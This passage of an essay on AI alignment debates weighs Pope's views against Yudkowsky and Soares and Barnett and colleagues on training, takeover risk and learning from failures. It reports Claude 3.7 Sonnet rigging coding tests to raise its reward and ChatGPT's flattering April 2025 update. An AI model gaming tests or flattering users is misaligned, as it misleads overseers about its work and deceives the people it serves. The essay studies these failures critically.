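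A less dramatic but more useful example on the list is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Companies often train models on such tasks by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The score often comes from automatic tests, so if a model raises its score by rigging them, training makes it more likely to rig tests again. Pope's account of ice cream predicts this, but the example also shows how hard his remedy is to follow.

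This counts against Pope's 2023 claim that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. His example was a language model, which predicts text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without wanting to. That may still be true of learning to predict text, but reinforcement learning seems to push models closer to wanting the score. The result does not fully support Yudkowsky and Soares either, because pleasing the grader, though a wrong goal, is a fairly predictable one that developers can look for. The training run also included no safety training, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning encourages on its own, and a finished product may behave differently.

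Training on more kinds of task could favour a general aim over a narrow trick. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward in only ten, so the model has little chance to learn it. A habit of working out what the grader will reward is useful in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are. So is a habit of honestly doing what the user asked, provided that graders reward it. Which habit training favours depends on how often the two lead to different actions, which happens whenever the model can fool the grader.

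ChatGPT's flattery is a more encouraging case. OpenAI released an update in April 2025, users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, and the company withdrew the update within days.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, with engineers releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI's language models became much more obedient in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the mistake. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp line. They say AI systems will spend time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that people can still learn from failures in that range.

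People can only learn from failures they notice, and flattery is easy to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness reveals little about what it wants, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same suspicion about anybody. They say a coworker who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

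They are right that friendly behaviour is no sign of a hidden plot. But people trust colleagues partly because they have long experience of humans, and they have only a few years' experience of AI models. Some of those models have already cheated on tasks, so it is reasonable to want more evidence than friendliness before giving one a great deal of power.
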